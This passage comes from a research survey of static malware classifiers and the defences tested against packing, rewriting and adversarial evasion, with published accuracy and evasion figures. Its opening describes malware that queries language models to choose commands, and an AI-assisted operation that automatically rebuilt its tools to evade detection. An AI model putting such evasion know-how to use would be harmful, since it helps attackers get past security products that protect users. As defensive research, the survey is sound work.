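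Other malware uses language models without rewriting itself. Google's analysts found that a Russian state-backed group had used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL queries a model for commands to collect information and documents. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries four models before choosing its next action. Using models in this way makes the malware's behaviour less predictable, but does not necessarily change the file that a static classifier examines.

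Attackers can also have a model rewrite malware before they send it out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, whose AI-assisted workflow automatically rebuilt and redeployed its tools when security products detected them, though people still set the targets. Anthropic, whose Claude models the report covers, warns that such automation could remove much of the work that static detection used to create for attackers. Antipov's *Касперский нашёл вредонос? ИИ перепишет его и попробует снова* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name the security products involved.

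Automatic rebuilding gives an attacker many attempts. If each new version independently had a 10% chance of evading a classifier, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real versions are not independent, because they share code and design. A classifier that relies on a feature they all share might catch every version. If it relies on something easy to change, nearly all later versions might evade it once one has.

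No one appears to have published a measurement of how self-rewriting malware from real attacks affects static classifiers. Google's and Anthropic's accounts concern evasion of security products in general, and PROMPTFLUX is a script, not a compiled program. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers generated the variants themselves, such as Akil and colleagues' test with ten malware samples. A direct test would compare a classifier's detection rate on captured malware before and after rewriting, at a fixed false positive rate, and check that the rewritten versions still work. It would also need benign programs rewritten by the same language model, because otherwise a classifier could score well just by recognising the model's coding style.

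## Tests of defences that change what the classifier sees

Packing and rewriting cause errors by changing the features a classifier relies on. Some defences keep the learning method and change its input. Researchers have restricted classifiers to features that survive packing, converted rewritten code to a standard form, unpacked files before classifying them, and added a record of what each program does when it runs.

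### Keeping only some features

A feature φ is invariant under a change T if

φ(T(x)) = φ(x) for every file x.

A classifier that uses only invariant features gives the same answer before and after the change. A useful feature also needs some information gain, because a feature with the same value in every file is invariant under any change but doesn't help the classifier predict the label.

The Rich Header meets both conditions for some packers. The table gives the full results of the 2020 test in which Aghakhani and colleagues trained a random forest on files found in circulation and tested it on repacked files.

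| Packer (2020) | Share of files that keep the Rich Header | False positive rate, all features | False positive rate, Rich Header only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petite | 100% | 74.85% | 8.44% |
| Themida | 100% | 43.41% | 12.23% |
| UPX | 100% | 50.46% | 18.32% |
| PECompact | 100% | 66.48% | 22.56% |
| tElock | 100% | 99.28% | 32.38% |
| PELock | 21% | 60.79% | 99.72% |
| Obsidium | 30% | 82.10% | 100% |
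| MPRESS | 20% | 89.93% | 100% |
| kkrunchy | 20% | 100% | 100% |

For the five packers that always keep the header, the average false positive rate fell from 66.9% to 18.8%, and the classifier still missed less than 2% of the malware. For the other four, it flagged nearly every benign file. Missing headers alone would not fully explain this, since these packers kept the header in 20% to 30% of files. Perhaps most of those files were malware.

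Training favours the features that best separate the training files, whether or not those features survive packing or other changes to the file. A defender who wants features that survive has to test for this separately, for example by packing known files and checking which feature values change.

Removing features that fail on one packer can make results worse on others. In the 2020 withheld-packer test, dropping all byte n-grams reduced false positives on kkrunchy but increased them on most other packers. It also increased the share of malware missed from 3.29% to 10.37% for Themida and from 4.34% to 9.02% for UPX. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published rates, fell from 85.7% to 78.8% on average across the nine packers, although the lowest value for any packer rose from 57.2% to 62.5%.

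A set of features is robust only against particular changes, whether the program is packed or rewritten. For example, metamorphic rewriting can leave a program's imports untouched, while the packer Themida removes nearly all of them.

### Converting rewritten code to a standard form

Code normalisation is meant to undo the rewriting, so that different copies of a virus look the same before a scanner compares them. No normaliser can do this perfectly, because a perfect one would give two programs the same form exactly when they were equivalent. Comparing forms would then show whether any two programs were equivalent, and Cohen proved that no procedure can always do that. Practical normalisers therefore target particular kinds of rewriting.

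Lakhotia and Mohammed (2004), in *Imposing Order on Program Statements to Assist Anti-Virus Scanners*, addressed reordering and renaming. Their method works as follows:

1. It finds out which statements depend on one another and groups those that can change places without affecting the result.
2. It describes each statement in a way that ignores variable names, and sorts the statements in each group by their descriptions.
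3. If two descriptions are identical, it tries to separate the statements by other properties, such as how many later statements use their results.
4. It renames the variables according to the new order.

A program might contain the statements a = 5, b = 5, c = a + b and d = a × 2. The first two can swap places, and so can the last two, which gives 2! × 2! = 4 versions. When every variable is written as I, the last two become I = I + I and I = I × 2, so sorting fixes their order. The first two both become I = 5, but they can still be told apart because two later statements use a and only one uses b. All four versions therefore end up identical.

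Lakhotia and Mohammed tested the method on five collections of ordinary C programs. On average, it reduced the share of statements that could be reordered from 55% to 6%. The table gives the number of possible orderings in their 2004 test.

| Programs (2004) | Possible orderings before | Possible orderings after |
|---|---|---|
| Bison, a parser generator | 1.8 × 10⁶¹ | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cook, a build tool | 2.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
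| SNNS, a neural network simulator | 1.4 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁶ |
| Fractal programs | 9.1 × 10⁸⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁸ |
| Computer vision programs | 1.3 × 10¹¹³ | 203 |

A signature only has to cover a stretch of code whose order is fixed, so a scanner might not need 10¹⁷ signatures for one virus, which would be too many to store.

The larger difficulty is that these programs were unobfuscated source code, which Lakhotia and Mohammed call a best case. A scanner would first have to disassemble a virus and probably translate it back into a higher-level language. It would also have to remove dead code and unnecessary jumps, and the researchers note that the order of such steps was an open question. They did not test the method on viruses, and they reported neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate. Normalisation could increase false positives because it discards differences that sometimes distinguish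 one program from another.

In *MetaHunt*, Wang, Xu and colleagues normalised compiled programs in 2019. They used dynamic analysis, recording the instructions that each program executed. Their system rejoined blocks of code that rewriting had split and removed branches whose condition always had the same outcome. It then used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical statements, to find blocks that did the same thing, and stored them in groups.

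The researchers ran the system on 1,400 variants from nine rewriting engines, including 300 versions of gzip, an ordinary compression program. After 1 to 6.8 hours, depending on the engine, comparing more variants produced little or nothing new. The largest group contained 34 versions of one block.

An engine can produce many programs from a few parts. Ten blocks with 34 versions each can form 34¹⁰ programs, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, but a scanner that recognised blocks individually would need only 340 entries.

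Wang and colleagues measured how long the comparisons took to level off. They did not measure how much malware the groups would help a scanner catch or how many benign programs would match them. The system can also analyse only the code that runs, and malware can stop when it detects the emulator. The groups may be the system's most useful product for static analysis, since an analyst could compile them once for each engine and then use them on files without running those files.

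### Unpacking before classification

Normalisation needs readable instructions, so a scanner has to unpack a packed file first. Generic unpackers do this without knowing the packer. They run the file and try to capture the original program from memory. Aghakhani and colleagues list four assumptions that such tools tend to make, and known packers violate all of them:

- **The whole original program is in memory at some point.** Type V and VI packers reveal it only in pieces.
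- **The original code appears in the last layer of unpacking.** This is not always so for Type III packers, the most common type.
- **The unpacking routine and the original program run separately.** Type IV packers mix them.
- **Both run in the same process.** Aghakhani and colleagues' AES tool starts the original program in a new process.

Some packers, such as tElock, also stop when they detect a debugger, a tool for examining running programs. Some unpackers are harder to detect, but they can be too slow for routine use.

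Because unpacking takes a lot of computation, antivirus companies want a quick static test to identify the files that need it. Signature tools are a weak filter; PEiD, for example, misses about 30% of packed files. The usual alternative is to treat entropy above about 7 bits per byte as a sign of packing. Entropy depends only on how often each byte value occurs, not on the order of the bytes, so scrambled data can have the same entropy as ordinary code. Compressed images can also push an unpacked program's entropy above the threshold.

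### Recent packing detectors

Li, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection*, looked for a sign of packing that depends on order. Their detector, Pack-ALM, disassembles the whole file, including data that was never code. The researchers call the instructions produced from this data pseudo-instructions, by analogy with made-up words that look like real ones. Pseudo-instructions may be valid individually but rarely fit together, and some refer to addresses outside the program.

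Pack-ALM uses the same kind of neural network as a language model. Li and colleagues first trained it to fill in missing parts of instructions from 4,207 unpacked programs. They then trained it to label short stretches of a file as instructions, ordinary data or packed data. A simpler classifier uses the pattern of labels to decide whether the whole file is packed.

| Method (2025) | Unpacked programs flagged | Files from standard packers missed | Low-entropy packed files missed |
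|---|---|---|---|
| Pack-ALM | 0.30% | 0.95% | 4.68% |
| Detect It Easy | 0% | 12.37% | 99.04% |
| PackGenome, a signature tool | 0% | 31.04% | 96.49% |
| Entropy of 7 or more | 17.26% | 23.65% | 99.97% |

The 0.95% comes from a test on 3,776 files, and Li and colleagues kept the packers used in it out of the training data. This is far better than malware classifiers do in such tests, probably because Pack-ALM only has to recognise that data is scrambled, not identify what it hides.

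The other two figures for Pack-ALM are less certain. Its training data included files made with low-entropy techniques, so the last column does not test an entirely new kind of packing. The entropy rule was bound to fail in that column because the files all have low entropy. The unpacked test programs came from SourceForge, a software site that also supplied some of the training programs, so false alarms may have been rarer than they would be on programs from elsewhere.

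Another approach converts the file into a greyscale image. The better of the two main networks in *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* was 96.5% accurate on files from packers it had trained on. It flagged 2.2% of unpacked files as packed and missed 4.8% of packed ones.

The paper's claim that the networks generalise to many unfamiliar packers has little support, because the researchers used only one, which they had altered, to pack the 2,866 benign programs in the test. Plots of the networks' confidence suggest that the better network missed few of these files, but the paper gives no error rate. After the alteration, Detect It Easy recognised none of them, so the networks had an advantage over signatures in this case.

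Detecting packing does little to identify malware by itself, because so many legitimate programs are packed too. *ViPER*, an image-based malware classifier from 2026, therefore uses its packing estimate only to adjust its verdict:

final score = malware score + 0.3 × correction

The network learns the correction from its own estimate of whether the file is packed, so in principle it can classify packed and unpacked files by different criteria.

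Adding the packing estimate and the correction raised the network's balanced accuracy on 30,000 test files only from 84.96% to 85.21%. When the researchers retrained the full model from a different random starting point, it reached 85.85%, so chance variation between training runs was larger than the gain. They do not report accuracy separately for packed and unpacked files, which would show whether the correction improves results on the files it is meant to help with.

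ViPER's packing estimate had a balanced accuracy of 96.88% against labels from Detect It Easy, a tool that often misses unfamiliar packers. A file with a private packer could therefore be labelled unpacked in both training and testing. The study did not test ViPER on packers withheld from training. As a malware detector, ViPER caught only 46% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Adding a record of behaviour

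A classifier can also use dynamic features, which are recorded while the program runs. Sun and colleagues gained a few percentage points of accuracy this way in 2022. In 2023, Dambra and colleagues found dynamic features more useful than static ones on new malware families.

How a model combines static and behavioural evidence affects its accuracy. In *Fast and Efficient Malware Detection with Joint Static and Dynamic Features*, Ngo, Truong-Huu and colleagues (2022) described each program with 2,381 EMBER features, 33,338 opcode features and 1,048,576 features that recorded calls to Windows functions and the values passed to them. Behavioural features made up 97% of the total and could have outweighed the rest if the lists had simply been joined, so the researchers trained a neural network to compress each list to the same length before combining them. On 86,709 files, this improved accuracy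 by up to 2.38% over earlier models.

In the 2022 experiments, the combined model took about 70 seconds per file because it had to run each one. At that speed, a company would need about 380 sandboxes running continuously to process the 467,000 malicious files a day that Kaspersky counted in 2024. If three-quarters of those files were packed, running only the packed ones would still require about 280 sandboxes.

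Ngo and colleagues reduced the cost by using the combined model as a teacher for a smaller one that received only static features. The smaller model, or student, learned by minimising

w × (disagreement with the true label) + (1 − w) × (difference from the teacher's probabilities),

where w sets the balance between the two. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the labels, because they show which files were clear cases and which were doubtful. In 2022, the student was 97.81% accurate, about the same as the teacher, and took 0.19 seconds per file. One or two machines could keep up with Kaspersky's count at that speed.

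The student can learn which static features tend to accompany malicious behaviour, but it cannot infer behaviour that left no trace in the file. If a packer makes a malicious and a benign program identical in every static feature, the student must give both the same score, however well the teacher could tell them apart. High accuracy on an ordinary test set therefore doesn't show that the student would stay accurate on strongly encrypted files.

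The main objection to dynamic features is that malware can behave differently while it is being analysed. Ngo and colleagues describe malware that stays inactive until it detects a human user, and other malware that waits before acting. The Nap trojan of 2013 delayed its suspicious behaviour for ten minutes, whereas Cuckoo, the sandbox Ngo and colleagues used, stops after two minutes by default. Aghakhani and colleagues add that a virtual machine may not resemble the computers the malware targets.

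Malware that does nothing malicious in a sandbox leaves a record that looks harmless. A classifier that combines static and behavioural features can still detect it if the packer left informative static features. If the program is also fully encrypted, neither kind of feature provides much evidence.

Longer observation and less detectable sandboxes reduce this problem but require more resources per file. Ngo and colleagues also mention Scarecrow, a defence that makes ordinary computers look like analysis environments, so that malware designed to hide from analysts does not act on them either.

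## Tests of retraining, ensembles and hardened models

Retraining is the simplest way to adapt a classifier to altered malware. If the new training files contain the alterations, the model may learn to recognise them. How well this works depends on whether the added code also appears in benign programs.

### Retraining on altered viruses

Toderici (2012), in *Chi-Squared Distance and Metamorphic Virus Detection*, used a modified version of Lin's generator, which disguises viruses as benign programs, to test retraining. Toderici began with 200 NGVCK viruses and 40 Cygwin utilities. The generator added dead code, subroutines copied from the utilities, or both to the viruses. The amount of each ranged from 0% to 40% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave 25 combinations.

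Each hidden Markov model had two states and was trained on 160 viruses. Toderici tested it on the other 40 viruses and the 40 utilities, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. The table gives the 2012 results.

| Viruses used for training (2012) | Accuracy on unaltered viruses | With 40% dead code | With 40% copied subroutines | Average of all 25 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.75% | 90.25% | 77.25% | 84.09% |
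| 10% dead code | 99.50% | 100% | 76.75% | 88.12% |
| 10% copied subroutines | 62.25% | 71.25% | 57.00% | 63.46% |
| 10% of each | 64.50% | 78.25% | 57.00% | 66.35% |

Training on dead code solved that problem but did not help with copied subroutines. Toderici suggests that the generator kept inserting similar junk instructions, which would have made them a recognisable sign of the virus. Copied subroutines are ordinary benign code, so training on them makes the model treat benign code as typical of the virus family and give benign programs higher scores.

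The test may exaggerate this effect, because the subroutines came from the same utilities that served as the benign test files. But the accuracy figures are biased upward, because each uses the threshold that worked best on the test files.

Toderici also trained models on 32 of the utilities instead of on viruses, so that a low score indicated malware. These models averaged 98.32% accuracy in 2012 and never fell below 97.5%. The test had 40 viruses and only eight benign files, so labelling everything a virus would have been 83.3% accurate. It also included no legitimate software from other sources, which a model trained only on Cygwin utilities might flag as malware.

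### Retraining as malware changes

Antivirus companies also need to retrain because new malware keeps appearing. A time-ordered test measures how much retraining helps. Researchers train a model on files from before a set date and test it on later ones. They then move the date forward, retrain and test again, and compare the results with a model they never retrained. A random split cannot replace this test because it puts some of the newest families and packers into the training data.

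Saxe and Berlin's 2015 test and the EMBER2024 test each used a single cut-off date, so they show how well a model works on newer files but not how much retraining would help.

Gibert and colleagues' 2024 withheld-packer test gives an idea of the best case for retraining on a new packer. LightGBM raised far fewer false alarms on files from a common packer once it had trained on files from that packer. A company can only get this improvement once it has enough labelled files from the new packer, both malicious and benign.

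Labelling takes time. Under EMBER2024's 30-day rule for benign files, a retrained classifier could not learn from a new legitimate program for at least a month. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can also poison training data by contributing files to the collections that companies use for retraining.

### Competing Markov models

Retraining doesn't remove one weakness of a single Markov model. A program that uses common opcodes in a common order can score well under almost any model, so there may be no threshold that separates a virus family from benign software.

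In 2015, researchers tried letting several models compete, a method they called the dueling HMM strategy. They trained some models on virus families and others on benign programs, with separate models for different compilers and for hand-written assembly code. Their detector flags a file with opcodes o if

highest log P(o | virus model) > highest log P(o | benign model).

Anything that makes a file likely under every model raises both sides equally and so cancels out.

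The researchers tested the method on MWOR, a worm that Madenur Sridhara and Stamp designed to evade Markov detectors. MWOR contains dead code from Linux utilities and could evade a single model once it had more than 2.5 times as much dead code as worm code. In the 2015 test, the competing models made no errors even when it had four times as much.

The method was less successful on MetaPHOR, a metamorphic virus that infects existing programs. In 2015, the competing models detected 51 of 60 infected files and wrongly flagged four of 370 benign ones. A single model with a similar miss rate would have flagged more than half of the benign files.

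Scoring each file against several models took two to three times as long as using one. Using a single model to classify the clear cases first reduced this to between 1.1 and 2.5 times, with no loss of accuracy.

These results apply to known engines. Each virus family had its own model, and the MWOR models were trained on copies of the worm with the same proportion of dead code as the test copies. The evidence on false positives is also limited, because only 16 of the 370 benign files were Linux utilities, the kind of program MWOR imitates. With no false positives among 16 files, the true rate could still be as high as about 17%.

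### When ensembles fail together

An ensemble combines several models, for example by majority vote. It helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each miss 10% of malware. If their mistakes are independent, the share that at least two of them miss is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If they all miss the same files, the ensemble still misses 10%.

Strong encryption causes classifiers based on byte n-grams, opcode n-grams and raw-byte networks to make the same mistakes, because it hides the same content from all of them. Similar biases in their training data can have the same effect. The learning-based antivirus engines that Aghakhani and colleagues tested for their 2020 study mostly flagged the same harmless programs packed with Themida, so a majority vote would have flagged those programs too.

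Toderici tested an ensemble of two models that use opcodes differently. One was the Markov model, which depends on their order. The other ignored order and measured how far a file's opcode frequencies were from the expected ones:

D² = Σ (observed frequency − expected frequency)² / expected frequency

The table shows average accuracy over the same 25 combinations of inserted code.

| Files used for training (2012) | Markov model | Opcode frequencies | Both combined |
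|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered viruses | 84.09% | 79.43% | 86.25% |
| Viruses with 10% dead code | 88.12% | 82.72% | 89.40% |
| Viruses with 10% copied subroutines | 63.46% | 89.74% | 92.48% |
| Viruses with 10% of each | 66.35% | 91.45% | 91.61% |
| Benign utilities | 98.32% | 90.70% | 98.26% |

The main benefit of combining the two models in 2012 was protection against choosing the less accurate one. The Markov model was more accurate in three of the five experiments and the frequency measure in the other two, but the combination was always close to the better model or ahead of it by at most 2.7 percentage points. This small gain suggests that the weaker model corrected few of the stronger one's mistakes.

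Models can differ more on packed files. In Gibert and colleagues' 2024 tests, MalConv learned to classify files packed with one encrypting tool, while LightGBM did not. An ensemble of the two could do well on those files only if it had some way to identify MalConv as the more reliable model.

An ensemble's output can also determine how a file is processed. Park and Yener describe McBoost, which combines heuristic and n-gram classifiers to detect packing. It runs packed files in an emulator to unpack them, and a separate n-gram classifier then checks for malware. This gives the final classifier new evidence, but it relies on unpacking, which some packers defeat.

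Researchers can also make the models differ on purpose. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018) proposes a vote among networks that each use a random subset of the features. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) describes a version with five networks, each trained on 80% of the data and half of the features. The team behind the framework won the AICS'2019 Challenge, a contest whose organisers did not disclose the attacks they used. An attacker who changes a few features may mislead only some of the networks. Packing is harder to resist this way because it changes headers, imports, strings and n-grams together, which affects every subset.

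### Training on changes chosen to mislead

Each of the five networks also trained on altered examples, a method called adversarial training. It looks for model settings that minimise

λ × (error on the most misleading permitted version of a file) + (1 − λ) × (error on the original file),

where λ sets the balance between the two. The most misleading version depends on the model, so researchers have to keep producing new ones as training proceeds.

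*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks. Most of the defences borrowed from image classification worked poorly on malware, but adversarial training was an exception.

Adversarial training used to be too slow for raw-byte networks, because every altered program has to keep working. In 2023, Lucas, Pai and colleagues made it practical in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* by spreading the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers. They used three kinds of attack, which rewrote instructions in place, moved code to another part of the file, or added content that never runs. They tested each trained network on 100 malicious files, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

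A 2024 follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, compared the most robust network from each kind of training. The middle columns of the table show how often each attack succeeded. Each range covers the results under three limits on the size of the change, from 1% to 5% of the file.

| Training (2024 comparison) | Rewriting in place | Moving code | Adding content | Ordinary malware detected | Computing time |
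|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 78–99% | 65–95% | 96% | – |
| On rewriting | 7% | 57–88% | 70–94% | 96% | 341 days |
| On moved code | 13% | 5–11% | 36–71% | 93% | 117 days |
| On added content | 19% | 50–80% | 19–50% | 87% | 6 days |
| On all three | 13% | 10–21% | 9–33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 5–16% | 8–17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training on one kind of attack protected best against that kind. Some protection carried over to other kinds, especially from moved code to rewriting, but training on rewriting left the network almost as vulnerable to added content as before. Training on all three kinds gave broader protection but lowered detection of ordinary malware from 96% to 91%.

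Training on random code changes helped much less than training on changes chosen to mislead the model. In the 2023 experiments, training on randomly moved code reduced the success of the code-moving attack only from 90% to 78%, while training on code moved to mislead the network reduced it to 13%. Training on code randomly rewritten in place had no effect on the in-place rewriting attack. Adding the output of an ordinary metamorphic engine to the training data is therefore unlikely to protect a classifier from an attacker who targets it.

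Training on files with larger changes can make a classifier worse. In 2023, Lucas and colleagues trained on files with added content of up to 5% of the file size. Detection of ordinary malware fell from 96% to 17%, and the attacks succeeded more often.

GreedyBlock, the 2024 study's method, saves time by altering the bytes that matter most to the network without making sure the program still works. It also discourages the network from relying on only a few bytes. The best GreedyBlock network matched the original's detection rate, and no attack succeeded against it more than 17% of the time. This network took about 11 days of computing time to train and some others took about a day, although the study's title refers to "hours".

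The 17% figure is probably somewhat optimistic because Lucas and colleagues trained hundreds of GreedyBlock networks and reported the one that did best against the attacks, which used only 100 malicious files. All the attacks required unpacked 32-bit programs, so neither study measured how adversarial training affects errors on packed files. The researchers suggested pairing their networks with a good unpacker.

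More recent work looks for protection that takes less computing time. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) proposes reducing the precision of input values by an amount that depends on the model's confidence. This rounding may remove small changes to those values, but it would not remove the changes made by packing, which replaces much of the file.

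### Models that count only evidence of malice

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, built models to withstand attacks that add benign content. In the simplest one, every weight in w is zero or positive, and the model labels a file malicious if

w·x ≥ t,

where t is a fixed threshold. Benign training files help to set t, but no feature can lower a file's score. If an attacker only adds features, the new vector x′ contains everything in x, so w·x′ ≥ w·x and a detected file remains detected.

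The researchers applied this restriction to a byte n-gram model and to MalConv. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the models but could only add content.

| Model (2018) | Accuracy on ordinary files | Ordinary malware missed | Malware that evaded after additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 2.8% | 95.4% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 89.4% | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| Byte n-grams | 95.5% | 1.3% | 100% |
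| Non-negative byte n-grams | 91.1% | 11.5% | 0% |

The restriction almost eliminated this attack in 2018, but the models missed at least four times as much ordinary malware. Precision hardly changed, so alarms were not noticeably more reliable. Fleshman and colleagues suggested running an ordinary model alongside a non-negative one and switching to the non-negative model when an attack seems to be under way.

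In theory, no files should have evaded non-negative MalConv. The researchers traced the 0.6% that did to the padding that MalConv adds to short files. The network had learned to treat padding as slight evidence that a file was malicious, probably because the malicious training files were smaller on average. The attacker's additions replaced the padding and so lowered the files' scores.

*Mal2GCN* (2021) describes a more general problem with non-negative MalConv, which several studies evaded by adding content. The paper attributes this to the layer that turns each byte into a vector of numbers, because restricting that layer's weights does not ensure that new bytes can only raise the score. Its own model instead applies the restriction to a network that analyses a program's functions, where the paper says the guarantee does hold for added code.

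A classifier is monotonic if additions never lower its score. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) describes classifiers by Incer Romeo and colleagues that are provably protected in this way, as long as their hand-built features meet the required conditions. The guarantee covers unlimited additions but no removals.

Packing removes or hides many of the features that a monotonic model relies on, so a detected program can fall below the detection threshold once it is packed. Fleshman and colleagues excluded packing from their 2018 study and recommended dynamic analysis for it. A non-negative model may also flag more packed benign programs, because signs of legitimate software, such as installer archives, cannot lower a score that the packer has raised.

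### Certificates for small changes

Many defences against adversarial examples fail when researchers design better attacks. Huang and colleagues note that such attacks had defeated the defences in six of nine papers accepted by a major machine-learning conference in 2018 before the conference took place. A robustness certificate avoids this problem for a limited set of changes by guaranteeing that a classifier gives the same label to every file within a stated distance of the original.

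RS-Del measures that distance in edits, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single byte. To classify a file, it makes many copies, deletes most of the bytes in each copy at random and runs MalConv on what remains. It then labels the file by a vote over the results. The researchers also trained MalConv on files with randomly deleted bytes, since a network trained in the ordinary way would perform poorly on them.

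The protection comes from the deletions. Suppose the method deletes each byte with probability p and an attacker replaces r bytes. In a share pʳ of the copies, all of the replaced bytes are gone, and MalConv sees the same thing as before the attack. With p = 0.995 and r = 137, this is true of about half the copies. If a share μ of the copies originally voted for the winning label, that label keeps its majority as long as

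μ − 1 + pʳ ≥ 0.5.

Huang and colleagues proved that this also covers insertions and deletions. With p = 0.995, the largest r that satisfies the condition is 138 when the vote is unanimous and 101 when μ is 0.9. Because μ has to be estimated from a limited number of copies, the certificate holds only with high probability.

In the 2023 tests, the median certified distance at this setting was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file's size. Accuracy on ordinary files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for MalConv without the defence. Lowering the share of votes needed to call a file malicious raised the median for malware to 582 bytes at the same accuracy. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes, without lowering that share, raised the median to 688 bytes but reduced accuracy to 83.7%.

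Accuracy fell more on a second collection, where certifying a median distance of only 68 bytes reduced it from 98.9% to 86.9% in a 2023 test. Classifying and certifying a file also takes on the order of a thousand runs of the network.

Even so, small distances can matter. When the researchers ran a set of industry signature rules on a sample of files, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could therefore defeat many signatures with changes small enough for the certificate to cover on some files.

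RS-Del also gave some protection beyond the certified distance. Huang and colleagues tested it in 2023 against six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits. It had the lowest attack success rate for four of them. The success rate of the attack that moves code fell by 20 percentage points.

DRSM, a method that Saha and colleagues proposed in 2023, can guarantee that a file's label will stay the same if an attacker changes only one continuous stretch of the file. It splits the file into chunks, classifies each one and takes the majority label. Suppose it classifies 15 of 20 chunks as malicious, and an attacker can alter any two neighbouring chunks. At worst, 13 chunks are still classified as malicious and 7 as benign, so the file's label stays the same. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks change several parts of a file and therefore fall outside this guarantee.

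Neither kind of certificate covers packing, which usually changes most of a file and so can alter nearly every chunk in DRSM. For RS-Del, encrypting even a tenth of the 300,000-byte example program would change nearly 30,000 bytes, far more than the certified 137. To cover 30,000 edits with an ordinary majority vote, RS-Del would have to delete all but about seven of the program's bytes in a typical copy, leaving the network almost nothing to classify.
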